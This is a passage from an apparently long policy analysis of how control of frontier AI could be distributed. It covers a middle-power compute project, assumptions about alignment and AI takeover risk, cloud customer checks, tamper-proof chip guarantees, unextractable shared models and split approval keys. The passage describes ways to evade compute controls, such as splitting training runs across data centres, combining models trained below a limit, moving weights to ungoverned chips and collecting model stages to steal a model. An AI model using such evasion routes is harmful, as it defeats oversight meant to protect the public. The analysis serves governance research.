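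Leicht (2026) gives a higher estimate in *The Moonshot*, written just after the US government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5. He estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. About $275–300 billion of that would buy and house three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. Staff would cost $65 billion, and another $80 billion would go towards keeping voters' support through measures such as cheaper electricity and payments to host regions. Leicht says his figures could be far off, but he is fairly confident of their order of magnitude.

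He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Washington could tempt other allies away with data centres and exemptions from export controls, and he doubts that Britain would refuse. Washington could also cut off the project's supply of chips. To prevent this, members would threaten to withhold the European lithography machines and other supplies that American chipmakers need.

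Leicht sees little strategic value in a project that stays a few months behind. He argues that if the United States withholds its best models, a follower can no longer copy them and being second is not good enough, and that if it doesn't, importing models is cheaper. He overlooks the value of a backup supplier during a short cut-off, though downloaded open-weight models can already provide much of that backup. Leicht doubts that any government will pay for the full project.

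Even a successful project might change the balance only modestly. If it raised Europe's share of world compute from 5 to 15 per cent and lowered America's by the same amount, compute would be as concentrated as if it were split equally among 2.1 blocs, rather than 1.7.

Other researchers think middle powers can get more from influence than from building a model. Leicht and Ball's *The Race Worth Winning* (February 2026) argues that these countries should compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that they cannot match the two leaders across the whole industry. A post from Forethought advises them to help the United States stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed access to its AI, and to be ready to turn to China if Washington refuses. Its British author admits to a bias in favour of middle powers and warns that more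 centres of power could make war and racing more likely, and biological weapons harder to control. But the world would not depend entirely on one country's political system.

Some governments already support acting together on safety. In autumn 2026, twenty countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The signatories included the United Arab Emirates and Singapore as well as democracies, so they might find it harder to agree on who should run a joint project.

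### The assumptions that divide the positions

Four assumptions explain most of the disagreement. The table shows what each position assumes, sometimes only implicitly.

| | Several Western projects (Forethought) | Deterrence and denial (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A middle-power project (Abecassis and colleagues, Leicht) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment, meaning getting AI to do what its developers intend? | Hard, but with less than a 10% chance of catastrophe | Very hard if AI research runs itself at full speed | Not central; a responsible project may encourage others |
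| How far does attack outpace defence? | Not so far that several secure projects are unsafe | Far, in biology and critical infrastructure | Far enough that governments may stop the release of open weights |
| How large is the frontier's lead? | Possibly decisive, but rules can limit it | Large enough that rivals would rather sabotage than fall behind | Large enough to justify enormous spending |
| How trustworthy are the holders? | No single project deserves that much power | Threats can restrain most states, but not terrorists | A coalition of democracies is safer than dependence on Washington or Beijing |

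Forethought's conclusion depends most on distrust of a single holder, but its estimate of the alignment risk matters nearly as much. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger adds 3 percentage points to the risk of a coup and cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth. The merger does more harm than good if the takeover risk is 8 per cent, because it lowers that risk by only 1.6 points, but it is worthwhile if the takeover risk is 40 per cent, because it lowers it by 8 points. Forethought acknowledges that higher estimates of the alignment risk could reverse its conclusion, and that it has not modelled the comparison.

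Hendrycks and colleagues rely most on attackers' advantage over defenders when they decide who should be denied powerful AI. If defenders could repair critical systems quickly and stop new diseases from spreading, p would fall and the case for keeping AI from small groups would weaken. Their plan for states depends more on alignment and on the size of the lead. If developers could keep control of AI research, and a country lost little by being second, few governments would risk a war to stop a rival's training run.

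Leicht's case for spending $500 billion holds only if the lead is large and lasting and allies cannot rely on the American government. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil call the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They expect Washington to restrict its best systems sharply if that premium is large and progress is fast. They advise middle powers to control something the American industry needs, which they think would be useful in almost every scenario. In mid-2026, open-weight models were only about four months behind, so the premium on public models was still fairly small. It could grow quickly if developers stopped publishing weights, or if leading companies kept their best models to themselves and used them to speed up their own research.

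## Wide access with conditions attached

Governments can also manage these risks by setting conditions on access rather than fixing the number of holders. They could let many more people use powerful hardware if those people identify themselves, submit their plans for review or use chips with built-in limits. But somebody must have the power to enforce each condition, and could abuse it.

### Public computers

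The United States is building the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) to give researchers computing power and data. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for an operations centre, which is working out how the permanent version will run.

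Public programmes usually ask applicants for a research plan, an eligible institution and an estimate of the computing time they need. Reviewers then judge whether the science is good and whether the project will use the machine well. Some programmes also ask about ethics, but little public evidence suggests that any of them routinely assesses what a proposed model could do after training.

That omission is tolerable for most projects, because even a favoured project gets only around 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download a better model than it could train. Biology is an exception, because specialised models such as AlphaFold can need so little compute that a safety review limited to large runs would miss a model that helps design pathogens. Reviewers could instead ask every biology applicant a few questions about possible misuse. For large language models, a second check before developers release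 the weights would be more useful, because by then they can test the model.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that public facilities prioritise uses in the public interest, publish their eligibility criteria and have independent reviewers. These precautions matter because whoever allocates computing time gains power over researchers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) looked at the access programmes that African AI projects had used. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and none of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish. A researcher who depends on a company for next year's computing time may hesitate to criticise its models.

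Companies run many of these programmes. *After the Award* (2026) examines the terms that academics have to accept in ten programmes, six of which belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic. The sample left out research credits from Google Cloud and Amazon because their web pages did not explicitly mention AI. Public machines can reduce dependence on companies, particularly if more than one body allocates time on them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the EU's supercomputing programme places national centres within a European organisation. A researcher rejected at one level may be able to apply at the other.

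### Identity checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies already know who pays for their services. Under stricter "know your customer" checks, similar to those in banking, they would also have to find out who ultimately owns a customer and what the customer wants the chips for. Ansari describes a proposal in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings for when the total reaches certain fractions of a legal threshold. Providers would not need to see the customer's data or code.

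The US government already makes some access conditional on such checks. Under a rule in the Federal Register of 15 January 2026, Chinese buyers of certain chips must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The government has also promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for exports to some Middle Eastern countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

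The November 2026 rule on remote access extended the checks to data centres worldwide. According to the National Law Review, suppliers should keep records of how a data centre vets its customers and their indirect owners. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before selling. The government then considers licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

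Data centres that share a workload count as one under the rule, so a Chinese company cannot legally avoid the limit by dividing a run among several sites. A company that tried would be harder to catch, because each operator sees only its own part of the run. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have disguised the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP.

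Providers would have to share information about their customers to notice a run like that, and this sharing accounts for much of the loss of privacy. At $2 an hour, renting hardware up to the rule's limit costs about $36,000 a day, so few private individuals would reach it. But smaller customers may also have to reveal their owners, because several of them could belong to the same company. A shared database would also be commercially sensitive, since it could reveal projects that firms had not announced.

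Identity checks show who is renting the chips, but not whether the model is dangerous. A careless American company would pass the November checks, because the rule concerns where a customer or its parent company is based. For now, the US government gains most of the power from these checks, though its legal authority is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and supported a bill that would have expanded its powers. Other governments have also begun to ask for information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

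### Chips that can prove what they did

Hardware could provide the missing information about the training itself. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that passes. The design, known as flexHEG, could prove how much compute a model took:

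1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip and attaches a signed receipt to the result.
2. When another chip uses that result, its guarantee processor adds the new work to the total, without counting anything twice.
3. At the end, the processors combine the receipts into a short statement, such as "this model took less than 10^26 FLOP".
4. A regulator checks the signature on the statement, and learns neither the exact figure nor anything about the model's design.

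If someone opens the case, the system erases the secret key that signs the receipts. It could also destroy the chip by blowing fuses inside it.

The processor could only let owners prove claims, or it could also enforce rules. For example, it might block training above a compute limit or require a licence for large runs. It could keep the rules current by disabling the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months.

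The system would need to prevent subtle cheating. A developer could train several models separately, each below the limit, and then combine them into a larger system. It could also move a model's weights to ordinary chips and continue training there. Petrie and colleagues suggest cautious limits and a ban on exporting the weights of powerful models unencrypted. They acknowledge that no chip can detect intent, since the computation for finding a software flaw is the same whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it.

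Rules based on automatic safety tests would also be fragile. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports on joint tests by national AI safety institutes in which automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was usually greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A chip that stopped training because of one of these automated scores could easily stop the wrong run.

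David Dalrymple, the researcher who proposed the original idea, envisaged far more privacy. The chips would have enforced agreed rules entirely by themselves, and no authority would have needed to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. Nobody can yet define a safe model precisely enough for a chip to check, and states would not trust new hardware without occasional inspections, which would require a register of owners and locations.

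In April 2026 Ansari rated how close 20 hardware-related mechanisms were to use. The table gives the main results.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud usage records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections, account suspensions, export controls |
| Near-term | Identity checks on customers, chip registers, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | FlexHEGs, compute meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, off-switches |
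| Speculative | Shared keys for approving training runs, limits on links between chips built into the chips themselves |

These ratings are one researcher's reading of public documents, and secret prototypes may exist. Still, they are discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty soon, because the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least developed.

In the near-term location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

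Off-switches would also take up little space on a chip. One design scatters 10,000 small security blocks across it, each with about 40,000 transistors, which together equal about 0.5 per cent of the transistors in an H100. The blocks would be hard to protect from an owner who has the chip in a laboratory. Ansari thinks even a state could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a hidden weakness added during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

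### Open weights on governed hardware

Supporters of open-weight models hope that hardware like this could make the models safer. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that without a supervised alternative, people cut off from open models turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unapproved tools, and regulators can no longer track them. He would therefore let weights circulate widely but control the chips that run them, because chips are much harder to copy than files.

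He suggests beginning with three rules:

- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only on approved chips, which would prevent unauthorised copies.
- Chips would report regularly that they were following the rules, and would lose some functions if they missed a report.

The second rule is difficult to reconcile with open weights, which are supposed to free users from depending on a central provider. Restricting a model to approved chips makes its users depend on whoever approves the chips. But if anyone can download a usable copy, they can run it on an older chip instead.

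The older chips, those sold by the end of 2025, add up to about 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for 200 clusters that could each repeat the training of Grok 4 in about five months. Gomes compares the transition to the phasing out of leaded petrol, which also took years. If every new chip had the safeguards and the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the older chips would make up about 15 per cent of the total after two years. Frontier developers would then mostly use governed hardware, but removing a downloaded model's own safeguards takes too little computing to fall under the rule on large training runs.

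His evidence that restrictions displace risk is also indirect. In one survey he cites, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that people evade workplace rules, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if developers stopped publishing weights. His argument is more convincing as a case for good supervised services, because a university that can get cheap computing time on a monitored public machine has less reason to look for an unmonitored one.

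### A shared model that nobody can copy

Long's proposed network would split its jointly owned model into stages, as Pluralis did with Pluralis-8B, so no member's machine would hold a complete copy. But someone could still steal the whole model by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names until they had collected every stage.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make those pieces useless when combined. Every so often, two neighbouring stages change their parameters in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies the result by 4, for a combined factor of 12. If the first stage doubles its number to 6 and the second halves its number to 2, the combined factor is still 12. Later they do the same with a factor of 5, which gives 30 and 0.4. Someone who copied the first stage before this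 second change and the second stage after it has 6 and 0.4, which multiply to 2.4 instead of 12.

Real models use large tables of numbers instead of single ones. If V is the table at the end of one stage and U is the table at the start of the next, the change is

V ← V × T and U ← T⁻¹ × U,

where T is a random table and T⁻¹ is the table that reverses its effect. The stages then discard T, so a later thief cannot look it up.

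In tests on models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had a negligible effect on predictions. One change every 30 seconds slowed the larger model by about 3 per cent. A thief could try to repair mismatched pieces with further training, but this took at least 60 per cent as much compute as training from scratch. That would deter most thieves, although it falls short of Long's original aim of making theft cost more than training a new model.

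Parts of this method remain undemonstrated. Long and colleagues simulated the network on a single machine, using models at most about a fiftieth the size of Covenant-72B. They assume that most participants are honest and that no attacker has more than a small share of the hardware. By their formula, doubling an attacker's share of a seven-stage network makes a successful theft about 128 times as likely. Pluralis ran machines in all seven stages of Pluralis-8B, so the company could have assembled the whole model. The method also does not stop outsiders from training a rival model on the shared model's answers. Long's 2024 proposal left the design of the ownership credentials for later work.

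If the method did work at scale, members could charge for their model and enforce rules on its use. Those who contributed the most compute would probably have the most say. Regulators would lose power, because the method prevents outsiders from inspecting the weights or disabling them. Long and colleagues concede that this could help people run harmful services without fear of a shutdown. They suggest that a varied group of members monitor the model's behaviour and publish the results, but a group that profits from the model might not monitor it very strictly.

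### Who controls the conditions

An objection to all these arrangements is that whoever controls the conditions gains a new way to dominate others. The danger is greatest with chips, because anyone who can withhold an update or a licence can switch off somebody else's hardware. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* points out that the qualities that make compute easy to regulate also make it easy to monopolise. Gomes cites warnings that governments could use chip controls to shut down inconvenient research or protect favoured companies.

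One answer is to divide the key, much as some nuclear weapons need two people to launch them. Suppose that five governments each hold part of the key and each makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The number of signatures that a training run needs then determines which mistakes are common:

| Signatures needed | Harmless run blocked | Dangerous run approved |
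|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.001% | 41% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 41% | 0.001% |

A majority rule does well on both counts here, but only because the governments decide independently. Three close allies could act together, and countries without a key would have no say. Shared keys are also among the mechanisms Ansari calls speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled who would hold the keys and what would happen if a government failed to respond.

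States would also have to stay in the agreement, and those that make chips could leave by producing ones without guarantees. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, the agreement holds if a cheat has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and victory is worth no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. These limits are close to the point where cheating would pay. If the existing balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, a cheat can expect

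0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01.

A government that considered victory twice as good as the existing balance could expect 1.35 and would probably cheat.

Limiting what the key can do may protect owners better than dividing it. Petrie and colleagues suggest a kind of bill of rights for chips, a basic set of uses that nobody could revoke. Small clusters would always work, and larger ones could always run models that the authorities had approved as safe. A hospital could keep its systems running through any dispute between governments. But the authorities could not reliably correct a mistake in these permanent permissions, such as approval for a model that later proved dangerous. Chips that only prove claims and enforce nothing would be safer still for owners, though a regulator would have to punish violators by other means.

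Published rules help when the people they bind can use them to challenge a decision. Gomes wants public records of every enforcement action, rules that expire unless governments renew them, and seats for civil society groups that could appeal to independent reviewers. Current practice is far from this. The US government published its November rule and invited comments until January 2027, but the rule took effect before the comment period ended. Most of the data centres and customers it covers are in countries that had no vote on it.

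People can also escape unfair conditions if they have alternatives. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center drew on 36 interviews to map nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found working alternatives at every layer except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training, and concluded that these alternatives can be useful without matching the frontier.

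Many of their interviewees build such systems, and the builders wrote the three case studies, so the map may overstate how well the alternatives work. A separate catalogue by the non-profit Current AI is consistent with the gap in hardware. Of the 421 open-source AI products it describes in detail, 266 are software tools and only 20 are hardware projects (Willison, 2026, *Open Source AI Gap Map*). These counts don't measure quality, and one good chip design would matter more than a hundred minor tools.

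The gap makes conditions at the chip level harder to escape than the others. A university that dislikes the terms of a hosted model can download another. A country that objected to the rules built into Nvidia's chips could buy from Huawei instead if it could get enough chips, but it might then have to accept conditions from Beijing.
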